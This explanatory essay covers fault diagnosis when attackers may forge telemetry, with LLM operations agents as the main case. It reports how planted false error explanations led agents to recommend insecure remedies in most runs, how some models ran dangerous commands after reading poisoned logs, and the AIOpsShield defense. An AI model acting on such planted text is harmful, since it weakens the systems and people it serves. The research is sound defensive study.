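# Diagnosing faults when an adversary may have written some of the evidence

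## The problem: evidence that someone may have written to mislead

Root cause analysis traces a failure from its symptoms back to the fault that started it. Crash investigators do it with flight recorders, doctors with test results, and engineers who run computer services with the records those services keep. In a large online service, a single failure can cascade through many components, so the component that raises the alarm may be working correctly. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of automated diagnosis in cloud systems, calls the task essential and complex because of these cascades.

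People sometimes tamper with evidence to mislead investigators. A burglar might wipe camera footage, or an intruder might add log lines that point to a harmless fault. Investigators usually expect gaps and garbled records, but not deliberate deception. If someone has tampered with the evidence, they have to use that same evidence to work out both what failed and which parts of it to believe.

### How a diagnosis normally runs

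Telemetry is the set of records that a running system keeps about itself. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues) sorts it into logs (text entries about single events, such as an error), metrics (numbers measured over time, such as processor load) and traces (the path of one request through the services that handled it). Monitoring software collects telemetry, stores it for searching, and raises an alert when the data meet a set condition, such as too many "page not found" errors within a few minutes.

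*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) divides an incident into fairly standard stages: detection, triage (someone judges how serious the problem is and assigns it to a team), diagnosis and mitigation. The team chooses a mitigation to suit the cause it has identified, so a wrong diagnosis soon leads to a wrong action on a live system.

Language-model agents now do a good deal of this work. In the cycle that Pasquini and colleagues describe, an alert activates the agent, which queries the telemetry over several rounds and then submits a cause and a remedy to a person or to another agent that carries out the remedy. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells an agent that starts from an alarm or a ticket, compares telemetry with recent code changes and deployments, names a root cause, and proposes a fix for a person to approve. AWS lists five kinds of root cause that the agent can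 identify (system changes, input anomalies, resource limits, component failures and dependency issues), and false telemetry is not among them.

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes one such agent in enough detail to follow a diagnosis from start to finish. The agent, also called ARGUS, works on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across a large number of machines. When an alert arrives, ARGUS first looks up written troubleshooting procedures, similar past incidents and background notes. A language model then picks a query, gets the result, and either picks another query or writes its report. A built-in check sends the report back if it rests on too little evidence. For a program that keeps crashing, for example, the agent must have fetched both the program's state and its logs. The finished message gives a root cause, recommended fixes, and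 a list of evidence, each item labelled with its source.

The researchers broke a test system in ten different ways, and ARGUS named the correct root cause each time. Three of the faults set off the same alert, so the agent could not have got all ten right by matching alert names. Nobody had tampered with the evidence, but the design shows what might happen if somebody had. The source labels identify the tool that delivered an item, not the person who wrote it. Senja and colleagues did not trust the model's own statements of confidence, so they compute the confidence label from the share of queries that succeeded and from how many kinds of background material turned up a match. But a query that fetches a forged log line still counts as successful. If every query succeeds and two kinds of background material match, the label reads "Very High" even when some of the evidence is forged.

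Senja and colleagues also interviewed six on-call engineers. All six relied on the diagnosis and questioned the recommended fixes, which is sensible when the records are genuine. If someone has forged records, this means questioning the wrong thing, because a fix can perfectly suit a false diagnosis. One of the six did worry about the diagnosis, and warned that showing high confidence too early would send the team in the wrong direction.

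Pasquini and colleagues point out that research on these agents has mostly assumed that telemetry is accurate, and they describe an attack that exploits this assumption.

### Noise and adversaries

Records can contain errors even when nobody has tampered with them. Clocks drift, networks drop packets, and a thermometer may read half a degree high. These errors are noise, which in diagnosis means that they do not depend on what the reader will conclude. The thermometer reads half a degree high whether the operator is about to shut down the plant or leave it running.

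Because of that independence, an engineer can measure the noise while the system is working normally and count on it staying much the same during a fault. Independent errors also tend to cancel when averaged. If ten thermometers have independent errors of typically one degree each, their average has a typical error of about 0.3 degrees. With a hundred thermometers, the typical error is 0.1 degrees.

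An adversary chooses the error for its effect on the conclusion, so the operator loses both advantages. Someone who controls one of the ten thermometers and wants the average to be five degrees too high can set that thermometer fifty degrees too high. If the operator throws out wild readings, an adversary who knows this will choose a false reading just inside the limit. A sensor's good record doesn't protect the operator either, because an adversary can leave the sensor alone for years and falsify its readings only when they matter.

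A clever adversary can also make deliberate errors look like noise. The US Department of the Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a field manual for officers who plan deceptions, gives an example from February 1942, when three German warships escaped from the French port of Brest. The Germans had jammed British radar at the same time every day until the operators blamed the atmosphere for the interference. By the day of the escape, the operators had an innocent explanation for jamming that would ordinarily have been a strong hint that something was going on.

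Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine when a component may behave arbitrarily, including by giving different observers different information. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals around an enemy city trying to agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". Accidents can also cause Byzantine faults. For example, a failing circuit can put out a voltage halfway between a one and a zero, which two receivers may then read differently. An engineer who has prepared for arbitrary behavior doesn't need a theory of what the adversary wants, but has to allow for combinations of errors that no accident would produce, and needs more honest sources to make up for it.

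### What an adversary can do to a record, and why

An adversary can add a record of something that never happened, alter a genuine record, or delete one. For logs, adding is often the easiest, because many programs copy text from users into their logs without cleaning it. A user can then commit log forgery by sending text formatted to look like a separate entry. Altering or deleting a stored entry generally takes more access.

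In their first solution, Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives as it was sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. The first two assumptions prevent a traitor from interfering with messages between other generals or inserting fake ones, and the third lets the others notice when a traitor sends nothing. Ordinary telemetry has no such guarantees. A log entry usually carries no proof of who wrote it, and deleting one may leave no visible gap.

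Missing evidence is easy to overlook even when nobody is hiding it. One engineer told Senja and colleagues about an incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that a job had failed because the system could not fetch the packaged software it needed. The underlying cause was that a clean-up rule had deleted the package in a part of the system ARGUS could not access. Nothing in the message showed that this information was missing. An adversary who deletes the right records can deliberately cause the same kind of diagnosis, one that is accurate but leaves out the underlying cause.

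According to the Army manual, the purpose of deception is to make the target act or refrain from acting, not just to change what the target believes. Deception can do this in two ways, and both apply directly to diagnosis.

The adversary may want engineers to reach a wrong diagnosis. The manual calls this ambiguity-decreasing deception, and its victim ends up "especially certain and very wrong". It works best when it reinforces what the victim already believes, because maintaining a belief is generally easier than changing it. An adversary who wants engineers to investigate a false cause should therefore pick one they already suspect.

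An adversary may instead want to prevent any diagnosis. Ambiguity-increasing deception gives the target several plausible explanations, so that the target decides too late or never decides. An intruder who needs another hour inside a system can get it while the team argues about the cause, just as they could if the team were repairing the wrong machine.

This second aim is why blanket suspicion is a poor defense. A team that believes nothing is already at a standstill, and it throws away good evidence too. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft made a forced landing near Malines in Belgium. The officers aboard were carrying secret plans for the attack on Holland and Belgium, and they tried to burn them but failed. The Belgian authorities decided that the plans, which were real, must be a plant because the Germans could not be so careless.

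### The checkout failure

An invented case will make the rest concrete. One afternoon a shop's online checkout stops taking orders. The checkout service keeps its orders in a database on another server, and a network switch carries the traffic between the two. Before connecting, the checkout service checks the database server's certificate, a digital identity document with an expiry date, and does not connect if it has expired.

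The engineer on call considers three possible causes: the certificate has expired, the switch is failing, or an outsider is provoking the errors by sending requests that the checkout can't handle. Based on past failures, she gives the expired certificate a prior probability (her probability before she looks at the evidence) of 0.2. She takes these three causes to be the only possibilities, so the other two have a combined prior of 0.8.

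She has four kinds of evidence:

- A line in the error log, which reads that the database certificate has expired. Entries in this log include text that users can supply, such as a delivery note.
- Three dashboards, all showing a jump in failed secure connections to the database. One metrics collector feeds all three.
- Flow records from the switch, which are summaries of which machines exchanged data and how much.
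- The certificate itself, which she can read directly from the database server.

These records differ widely in provenance, meaning where each one came from and who handled it. The log line may be the checkout program's own report of an error, or it may be text a customer typed into a box. The flow records come from the switch, which is itself a suspect. If the switch has a Byzantine fault, it could drop half the traffic and still record all of it as delivered.

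The certificate is more trustworthy, because a customer can write anything in a delivery note but cannot change the expiry date on the database server. If the engineer suspects that a customer wrote the log line, the certificate gives her an independent channel, meaning a source of evidence that the suspect cannot write to. A channel is independent only relative to a particular suspect. The certificate would not help against an intruder who had taken over the database server, since the intruder could make the server present an old one.

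According to the Army manual, deception generally gets harder as the target gains more channels for confirming the real situation, but the more of those channels the deceiver manipulates, the more likely the target is to believe the false story. For the engineer, the number that matters is how many channels the adversary cannot manipulate, and the total on her screen is a poor guide to it.

### How much one record should count

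To say how strongly a record supports a cause, the engineer needs its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the record is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

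The odds that an expired certificate caused the failure start at 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose that in honest operation the log line appears in 90 percent of failures caused by an expired certificate and in 1 percent of other failures. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, and the new odds are 0.25 × 90 = 22.5, which is a probability of 22.5 / 23.5, or about 0.96. One log line has raised the probability from 0.2 to about 0.96, and most engineers would now renew the certificate.

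The arithmetic is right, but the 1 percent came from failures that nobody had staged, in which the line appeared occasionally by mistake. An outsider who is provoking the errors and wants the certificate to be blamed will plant the line every time. The line then has a probability of 1 if that outsider is at work and 0.9 if the certificate has expired, so it barely helps to tell the two apart. Ordinary noise would have left the likelihood ratio about where the engineer's past experience put it, but the adversary has deliberately changed that ratio, on which her conclusion depends.

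So before she calculates anything, she needs to find out who could have written each record and how many sources could be false without making her diagnosis wrong. After that she can check the readings against physics and against each other, look for signs of deleted or planted records, and find out whether reports that agree come from the same source. Only then should she decide how much each doubtful record should change her judgment, which test to run next, and when to stop testing and act.

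## Finding out who could have written each record

Several people and programs may have contributed to the line in the checkout's error log. The server's clock supplied the time, a developer wrote the fixed wording of the message, and a customer may have typed the text that the program copied into it. If the engineer judges the line as a whole, she will either believe the customer's text or discard the clock's time, so it is better to judge each field separately.

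A field's possible authors are all those who could have decided its content. The engineer can often list them without knowing who actually wrote it, because the list depends on how the system works, which she can look up or test.

Pasquini and colleagues give an example from a small social network that they used as a test system. A visitor requested a page that did not exist, and the web server logged the error. The visitor had complete control over the page address, which the server wrote into the entry twice, and over the "referrer", the address of the page the visitor had supposedly come from. The visitor had only some influence over the network address, because someone can change it by connecting from a different machine but can't put a sentence there. The server supplied the time and the error code.

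An adversary can usually influence numbers only in this limited way. A visitor can't type "400 failed requests" onto a dashboard, but can raise the count to 400 by sending 400 bad requests. The visitor can therefore use an accurate count to deceive whoever is diagnosing the fault.

Assigning authors to fields only works if the reader can tell where each field ends. In log forgery, a user can include a line break in their text to start what looks like a new entry, with a time and error code they chose. Formats that mark where each field ends, such as JSON, prevent this if the program uses them properly, but they don't stop a user from putting a false statement inside a field.

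A recorded time may be wrong even if no visitor can set it. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors handle time and evidence, cites measurements from 2007 in which only about 74 percent of some 8,000 web servers had clocks within 10 seconds of a reference clock. The survey adds that an attacker can shift a machine's clock from outside by interfering with the service that synchronizes it.

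### False explanations in error messages

When a program fails, it usually logs the input that caused the failure to help whoever investigates. Pasquini and colleagues tested what an outsider could do with this. The outsider in their study has no password, does not know which agent or model the company uses, and can only use the public website. The outsider causes errors that make the system log text containing a false explanation of the problem and a matching remedy. Anyone who applied the remedy would make the system less secure.

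The researchers ran this against three applications: the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The outsider aimed to make the agent either add an untrusted source of software, go back to an old version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 runs.

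None of the applications had any other fault. An alert went off when the system recorded more than 100 errors in a minute. The outsider had caused these errors, so the correct diagnosis would have been that somebody was sending bad requests. The researchers counted an attack as a success if the agent's remedy matched the one the outsider wanted. A separate model compared the remedies, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

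The attack succeeded in 90 percent of runs. GPT-4o gave the outsider's remedy 96 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 84 percent. The choice of application mattered slightly more: the rate was 97 percent on the social network, 92 percent on the shop and 82 percent on the hotel service. (A chart in the paper counts 13 failed runs for the hotel service, which does not fit, since 82 percent of 60 runs leaves 11 failures. In an earlier version, Pasquini and colleagues list the hotel results for each combination, and these add up to 49 successes and 11 failures.)

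The hotel service did better because outsiders could write into only one kind of record, which stored the addresses of their requests, and standard URL encoding garbled the planted text. The shop kept a lot of telemetry that outsiders could not write into, so the agent was less likely to come across a planted entry. Neither application had any defense against false evidence, and the limits on what outsiders could write were incidental.

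The attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 runs when the researchers had the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 inspect the systems on a schedule rather than in response to an alert.

For comparison, the researchers tried ten ordinary prompt injections, texts meant to replace a model's instructions with the attacker's. All of them failed. In 54 percent of those runs the agent recognized the text as malicious, and in 43 percent it ignored the text and diagnosed something else. They ran this test only on the social network, with the ReAct agent and GPT-4o, but that was the easiest setting for the attacker in the main experiment.

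The false explanations worked where the injections failed because the agent could act on them without abandoning its job. It was looking for a cause and a remedy, and the log appeared to contain both. Filters for injected commands have little to detect in a false statement of fact. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the planted explanations, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught 15 percent.

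The agents also made the false diagnoses more convincing. In one run, the outsider planted text blaming the web server software for the errors. The agent looked up the exact version the system was running, which the outsider had not supplied, and included it in its diagnosis. The version number was correct but had nothing to do with the errors, so a reviewer who checked it might well have trusted the rest of the diagnosis. Reviewers of such reports need to check the link between the detail and the failure, in this case whether that version produces those errors.

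### Tests with later models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were current in 2025 and are now well behind the best models. GPT-4.1 resisted more often than GPT-4o, so later models might do better still, but tests of later models have mostly measured something else.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave eight models the tools to run them, with 160 runs per model. Llama 3.3 70B carried out the planted command word for word in 86.2 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 52.5 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The low rates are encouraging, but a model that refuses a planted command can still believe a planted claim about what caused the fault.

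There is a hint of that in Shah's own data. Sonnet 4.6 never followed the planted text, but in 31 of the 160 runs it ran other dangerous commands that it had come up with itself. It ran none in 50 runs on harmless logs, so the planted text seems to have affected what it did. Presentation also mattered. GPT-4o refused one blatant command in all five runs, but carried out another that cited a made-up company procedure in all five. How well current models weigh one source against another is a question for later, but it matters much less to an engineer who can remove the planted text beforehand.

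### Tracing a harmless marker

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, a defense that finds the fields outsiders can write and hides their contents from the agent. It uses taint analysis, which marks some data and follows it through a system to see where it ends up. The engineers do the first four steps before the agent goes into service, when the records contain no text from real outsiders.

1. A program explores the application and lists its public inputs, such as forms, search boxes and the details that a browser sends with each request. Engineers who know the source code add any that the program missed.
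2. A second program sends a harmless marker, a string that occurs nowhere else, through those inputs. It deliberately causes errors too, since errors are what systems log most fully.
3. The tool searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including copies that the system has re-encoded or put into capitals. Wherever the marker turns up, the public is among the authors of that field.
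4. For each kind of record that contained the marker, the tool makes a template that separates the fixed wording from the variable parts. A language model writes the template for loosely structured logs. The tool swaps the marker for random characters in five copies of the record and rejects any template that fails to match all five, so that an unusual character is less likely to slip past later.
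5. Once the agent is at work, a filter compares each record with the templates and replaces the public fields with neutral labels. Whatever a visitor entered as a user name, the agent sees something like "User#12".

The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still notice that one user name appears in forty errors. The original records stay in storage, where people can read them. In the earlier version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues describe putting the original text back into the agent's finished report. They warn against this if a second agent will act on the report, because the planted text would reach that agent.

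AIOpsShield produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the filter on, none succeeded. The filter did little harm to ordinary diagnosis. On 12 tasks with real faults and no attacker, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the filter and 17 of 36 with it.

The defense uses the same exploring and error-causing programs as the attack, so the test could not have revealed inputs that those programs overlook, and real outsiders may try such inputs. The search in step 3 covers only the records that exist when it runs, so it will miss a marker if the application stores a visitor's text today and first logs it in a monthly report. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that some records have too little structure for any template to fit. The filter also does not protect against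 an intruder who can tamper with the agent's tools.

A more basic problem arises when the user's text is the cause. The faults in the 12 tasks were wrongly configured ports and a missing database account, which nothing a visitor typed could have produced. But if an unusual character in a delivery note crashed the checkout, the agent would see only "Note#7" and could not find the character. It could still report that every crash involved Note#7, and a person could then look up the original note.

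Leaving the text in place and telling the model which fields outsiders can write gave only partial protection in one test. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tried this on security logs with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. They treated six fields as open to attackers: the name a client program gives itself, the web address it requests, the data it sends, the internet names it looks up, the user name it tries, and the raw message. Planted text in those fields succeeded in 26.6 percent of cases on average. Marking the fields as untrusted data reduced this to 17.3 percent. The strongest defense they tried, which also limited the model to a few set answers, reduced it to 11.8 percent.

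The worst case was much worse than the averages suggest. When the model had to summarize an incident, planted text that imitated the layout of a finished verdict succeeded 96 percent of the time without any defense, and still 75 percent of the time with the fields marked. These figures are not directly comparable with the zero for AIOpsShield, because the attacks and models differ. There is still reason to expect a gap, because text that never reaches the model cannot influence it.

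### Fields that a cloud provider fills in

Companies that rent computers from a cloud provider can work out who wrote many log fields without an experiment, because the provider knows which fields it fills in itself. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) divides the fields of Amazon's activity log this way. Provider-derived fields, such as the credential behind a request, come from Amazon's own systems. Client-supplied fields, such as the names of stored files, contain exactly what the client sent.

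Manivannan and Alharthi set up a decoy storage area that no legitimate program has any reason to open, and had a language-model agent investigate anyone who touched it. They point out that a decoy makes planted text more of a problem. It exists to attract intruders, and if it accepts uploads, intruders can choose file names they expect a defender's software to read.

Their system decides which events belong to the same intruder by comparing identity, credential, network address and the resource involved. It takes all of these from provider-derived fields, so an intruder cannot confuse the grouping by writing misleading text in a file name. The design also calls for shortening client-supplied text, disabling any formatting characters and adding a notice that the text is data before it reaches the model, but the prototype does none of this. Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that such a notice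 would reduce the danger but not remove it.

A marker test can reveal that a program copies visitors' text into a field where no developer expected it, but it misses records that the test never triggers. A split based on the provider's design also covers rare records, but it requires accurate documentation, which a company's own software often lacks.

A provider-derived field can also be accurate and still mislead. Amazon's log correctly identifies the credential used to make a request. Manivannan and Alharthi assume that their intruder has stolen a working credential, so a reader who concludes that the credential's owner made the request will blame the wrong person.

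### What a tamper-evident log can prove

An intruder who gets into a machine can change or delete records already stored there, whoever wrote them. A tamper-evident log lets others detect the tampering but doesn't prevent it. Most designs use some combination of hash chains, digital signatures and storage on another machine.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, the logging program computes the code for each entry from the text of that entry and the code of the entry before it:

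code of entry *n* = hash(code of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

If someone alters entry 50, the stored code for entry 50 no longer matches its text. Correcting that code makes entry 51 fail to match, and so on to the end of the log. Removing or swapping entries breaks the chain in the same way. However, an intruder who controls the machine can use the hash function to recompute every code from the altered entry onward. The chain is useful only if an honest copy of a later code is stored where the intruder cannot reach it.

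Digital signatures make this kind of recomputation harder. The logging program signs its entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. An intruder who finds the secret key can sign forgeries, so some systems change the key at short intervals and erase the old one. Someone who breaks in at three o'clock then finds only the current key, which can't be used to re-sign entries from two o'clock.

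Sending each entry to a separate server is the simplest precaution. An intruder can still stop sending entries or send false ones, but has to break into the second server to change those already sent. The second server's copy also shows when entries have been cut from the end of the original log, which a hash chain alone does not. Removing the last hundred entries leaves a valid, shorter chain, so only somebody who knows how long it used to be will notice.

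None of this helps with events that never reached the log. Heinzl and Nissl note that there is a short delay between an event and the system committing its record, and that attackers can exploit this delay to make even a secure log lose records. They also note that the guarantee holds only if the logging software itself ran as designed.

Entries can be false even when all the checks succeed, because the checks establish only where the entries came from, in what order the program wrote them, and that nobody has altered them since. If a customer puts a false error message in a delivery note, the checkout server will copy it into the log, sign it and send it to safe storage, and every check will succeed. An intruder who has taken over the logging program can keep producing correctly signed false entries for as long as the program holds a valid key. The times in those entries may also look right,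 because a forged series of times can be perfectly consistent, as Heinzl and Nissl point out.

### How often researchers trust the evidence

The trusted base of a diagnosis consists of the parts of the system that the engineer assumes the adversary cannot alter. Every diagnosis needs one, because an engineer who trusts nothing can't even read a certificate. But relying on a trusted base is dangerous if the engineer doesn't know what is in it.

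Heinzl and Nissl looked at what researchers assume when they build intrusion detectors that work from an operating system's record of which program opened which file or connection. In October 2026 they reported on 38 eligible papers. In 28 of them, the researchers trusted the recording software or the stored evidence, or put manipulation of the evidence out of scope. The researchers did not work out in any of the 38 papers which of their conclusions would still hold if someone deleted, delayed or forged records. Heinzl and Nissl chose their papers partly by citation rate and added well-known systems, so the counts describe prominent research better than the products that companies use.

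Newer systems that use language models make the same assumption. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) has several agents investigate an attack together, and assumes that nobody can tamper with audit logs once the system has collected them. *LODESTONE* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links system events to published reports about known attacks. It also assumes untampered logs, and leaves prompt injection out of scope.

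There are decent reasons to assume that the log is untampered. The core of the operating system writes these records, and an ordinary program can't rewrite them. Finding an attack among huge numbers of harmless events is also hard even when all the records are genuine. But an untampered log still contains text that attackers chose. For example, when an attacker creates a file, the operating system records the name the attacker gave it.

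ProvAgent partly solves this, at least for program names. Yan and colleagues train it on what programs of a given name normally do. A program called "cat" normally reads files, so one that starts opening network connections will stand out. The attacker can choose any name, but must then make the program behave like others of that name or risk an alert. The record of that behavior comes from the operating system, which the attacker in this threat model does not control.

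### Authors of the checkout records

The engineer can now list who could have written each record. For each field, the table separates those who can choose the content from those who can influence it only by causing real events.

| Record and field | Who can choose the content | Who can only influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Error log: message | The checkout program; any customer, through the delivery note | Anyone who can cause an error |
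| Error log: time | The checkout server's clock; any customer, if a note can start a new line | Whoever runs the service that sets the clock |
| Three dashboards: failed connections | The one metrics collector | The switch or an outsider, by causing real failures |
| Flow records: amount of traffic | The switch | Anyone who sends traffic through it |
| Certificate: expiry date | The company that issued and signed it; the database server chooses which certificate to show | Nobody |

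An intruder who takes over one of these machines can write any field that the machine writes. The table assumes this hasn't happened and shows which records are useful for investigating each suspect. If the engineer suspects a customer, she should not count the log message as evidence for an expired certificate until she knows how it got there. She can't use the flow records to clear the switch, because the switch wrote them. The dashboards share one row because they have one author, and they only confirm that connections failed.

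The certificate's expiry date is the only field in the table that neither a customer nor the switch can influence. A faulty switch might garble it on the way to her screen, but the issuer's signature would no longer match.

If she isn't sure that delivery notes end up in the error log, she can run the marker test on that field: she places a test order that she knows will fail, puts a unique string in the delivery note, and searches the log for it. If the string appears, any customer could have written the line about the certificate, though the line may still be genuine, since the test shows only who could have written it. If the string doesn't appear, a customer might still have written the line, because some other kind of error might copy the note into the log.

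## How many false sources a diagnosis can survive

An engineer can know who could have written each record and still not know which records are false. Suppose the flow records show that the switch delivered all its traffic, while the dashboards show connections failing. Either the switch or the metrics collector may be wrong, and the engineer's evidence about each comes from machines that are also suspects. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, and they can say exactly how many sources may be false before an engineer can no longer identify the culprit from the reports.

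### Machines that test one another

In 1967 Preparata, Metze and Chien published a model, now known as the PMC model, of a system whose parts, called units, test one another. Each test produces a verdict that the tested unit is either working or faulty. A working tester always gives the correct verdict, while a faulty tester may give any verdict. An observer outside the system collects the complete set of verdicts, called the syndrome, and tries to work out which units are faulty.

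The three researchers were modeling broken hardware, without deliberate deception. But a faulty tester's verdicts can be arbitrary in their model, so it also covers a tester that an adversary controls. Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues point out in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) that the faults in this model correspond to what researchers now call Byzantine errors.

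A system is *t*-diagnosable if the syndrome always identifies every faulty unit, as long as there are no more than *t* of them. Barborak, Malek and Dahbura (1993), in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, give two conditions that any such system must meet:

- It has at least 2*t* + 1 units.
- At least *t* other units test each unit.

Hakimi and Amin showed in 1974 that meeting both conditions is enough if no two units test each other. If some do, the system must also meet a more complicated condition.

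### Why half the units are too many

Suppose a system has four units, two of them faulty. A and B report that they both work and that C and D are faulty, while C and D report the opposite. This syndrome can occur whether A and B or C and D are the faulty pair, so no analysis of it can identify which pair is faulty. The same thing can happen in any system of 2*t* units with *t* faulty ones, because the faulty half can report that it works and that the other half is faulty, just as the working half does.

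None of the four units is outside both sets of suspects. *The Component Diagnosability of General Networks* (Zhuang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule, which Dahbura and Masson had proved earlier. An investigator can always tell two sets of suspects apart only if some unit in neither set tests a unit in exactly one of them. That tester works whichever set is faulty, so its result is correct and shows which set to rule out. Two sets of *t* units can include every unit in a system of 2*t*, but a system of 2*t* + 1 always has at least one unit outside both.

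The same rule explains why each unit needs at least *t* testers. Suppose up to two units may be faulty and only E tests A. If E is faulty, its result for A is worthless, so A could be either working or faulty. A second tester would solve this, because if both testers were faulty, they would be the only two faulty units and A would have to be working.

### Five units, two of them faulty

In a circle of five units, let each unit test the next two. This meets both conditions for *t* = 2, and no two units test each other. Suppose A and B are faulty and give the most misleading verdicts they can.

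| Tester | Verdict on the next unit | Verdict on the unit after that |
|---|---|---|
| A (faulty) | B works | C is faulty |
| B (faulty) | C is faulty | D is faulty |
| C | D works | E works |
| D | E works | A is faulty |
| E | A is faulty | B is faulty |

Counting accusations does not identify the faulty units. A, which is faulty, and C, which works, have two accusations each. B, which is faulty, and D, which works, have one each.

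Working out what each possibility implies is a better method. If E were faulty, C and D would be faulty too, because both reported that E works. That would make three faulty units, but the limit is two. So E works and its verdicts are correct, which means A and B are faulty. That reaches the limit, so C and D work. This argument doesn't use A's or B's verdicts, so it would identify them as faulty whatever they had reported.

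Kameda, Toida and Allan turned this sort of reasoning into a general procedure in 1975. It assumes one state for a unit, either working or faulty, follows the consequences, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. According to Barborak and colleagues, the procedure is almost always more efficient in systems of fewer than 30 units than a rival method with a better worst-case guarantee.

The result also depends on how many tests there are. If each of the five units tests only the next one, the system is only 1-diagnosable. Suppose A and B are faulty again. E reports that A is faulty, D reports that E works, and C reports that D works. The engineer can still identify A, because if A were working, then E, D and C would all have to be faulty. But only A tests B, so she learns nothing reliable about B. She can replace A and run the tests again, and the new A will give a correct verdict on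 B. Repairing one unit at a time takes longer but needs fewer tests.

All of these conclusions depend on the limit. If three of the five units might be faulty, the ten verdicts in the table also fit the theory that C, D and E are faulty and only A and B are working. Zhu (2017), in *Generalized PMC model for the hybrid diagnosis of multiprocessor systems*, notes that a theory in which every unit is faulty fits any syndrome. The investigator therefore has to get the limit from somewhere other than the verdicts.

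The PMC model's assumptions about testing are also optimistic. Barborak and colleagues point out that no real test catches every fault, even in a simple unit. An adversary makes this worse, because a unit it controls can behave perfectly during every test and misbehave at other times. A real investigation therefore needs at least 2*t* + 1 units, and even that many may not be enough.

### Agreeing on an answer without finding the liar

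In the PMC model, a trustworthy person reads the syndrome and sees every verdict. In the problem that Lamport and colleagues posed, the generals have no such person. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, who can then compare what they received. Any of the generals may be a traitor, including the commander. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the one the commander sent.

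Three generals can't do this if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. The commander might be loyal, so Lieutenant 1 has to attack. If Lieutenant 2 did receive an order to retreat, he has to retreat by the same reasoning, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

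Coping with *t* traitors requires at least 3*t* + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger groups to a group of three. If nine generals could cope with three traitors, then three generals could cope with one traitor by each simulating three of the nine, which is impossible. Approximate agreement, such as agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes, requires just as many generals.

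Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can cope with one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, and each loyal lieutenant follows the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same decision.

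They can do this without knowing who the traitor is. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack and Lieutenant 3 to retreat. All three compare orders and attack. Lieutenant 3 has heard "attack" from both of the others, who can't both be traitors, and so knows that the commander is the traitor. But as far as Lieutenants 1 and 2 can tell, the commander may have ordered everyone to attack and Lieutenant 3 may be lying about it. Lieutenant 3 can't convince them by telling the truth, because a lying lieutenant would say the same thing.

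Agreeing on a value is therefore a different task from identifying the false source. An aircraft's control computers mainly need to agree, so that they can outvote a faulty one and keep the aircraft flying. Someone diagnosing a failure needs to know which computer is faulty. In Barborak and colleagues' comparison, outvoting requires several machines to do the same work all the time, while testing lets each machine do its own work, but a faulty one may produce wrong results before a test catches it.

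### What signatures change

If the generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, three of them can reach agreement despite one traitor. To convince Lieutenant 1 that the commander ordered a retreat, Lieutenant 2 has to show him that order signed by the commander. If the commander signed two different orders, Lieutenant 1 sees both and knows the commander is the traitor. If the commander signed only the order to attack, Lieutenant 2 has no such order to show. Lamport and colleagues found that with signed messages, loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

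That result assumes a general can tell when a message is missing. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, Lieutenant 1 can't know whether a second signed order is still on its way. This is why many practical systems need 3*t* + 1 machines even though they sign every message.

*TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number to 2*t* + 1 with a special network card. The card gives every outgoing message a number and a code that other machines can check. It never uses the same number twice, so a machine can't send different versions of the same message to different recipients. The reduction requires everyone to also trust the card, its manufacturer and its supply chain.

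### Which faults can be detected at all

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009), in *The Fault Detection Problem*, asked which faults the honest machines in a system can trace to the machines responsible. In their model, machines sign their messages, and every message arrives eventually but with no deadline. The only evidence is of messages that machines sent or received. For any group of suspects, every fault then falls into one of four classes:

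- **Non-observable:** everything the honest machines see is consistent with there being no fault.
- **Ambiguous:** the honest machines know that something is faulty, but can't be sure that any of the suspects is.
- **Omission:** the suspects did not send a message that they should have sent.
- **Commission:** the suspects sent messages that correct machines would never send.

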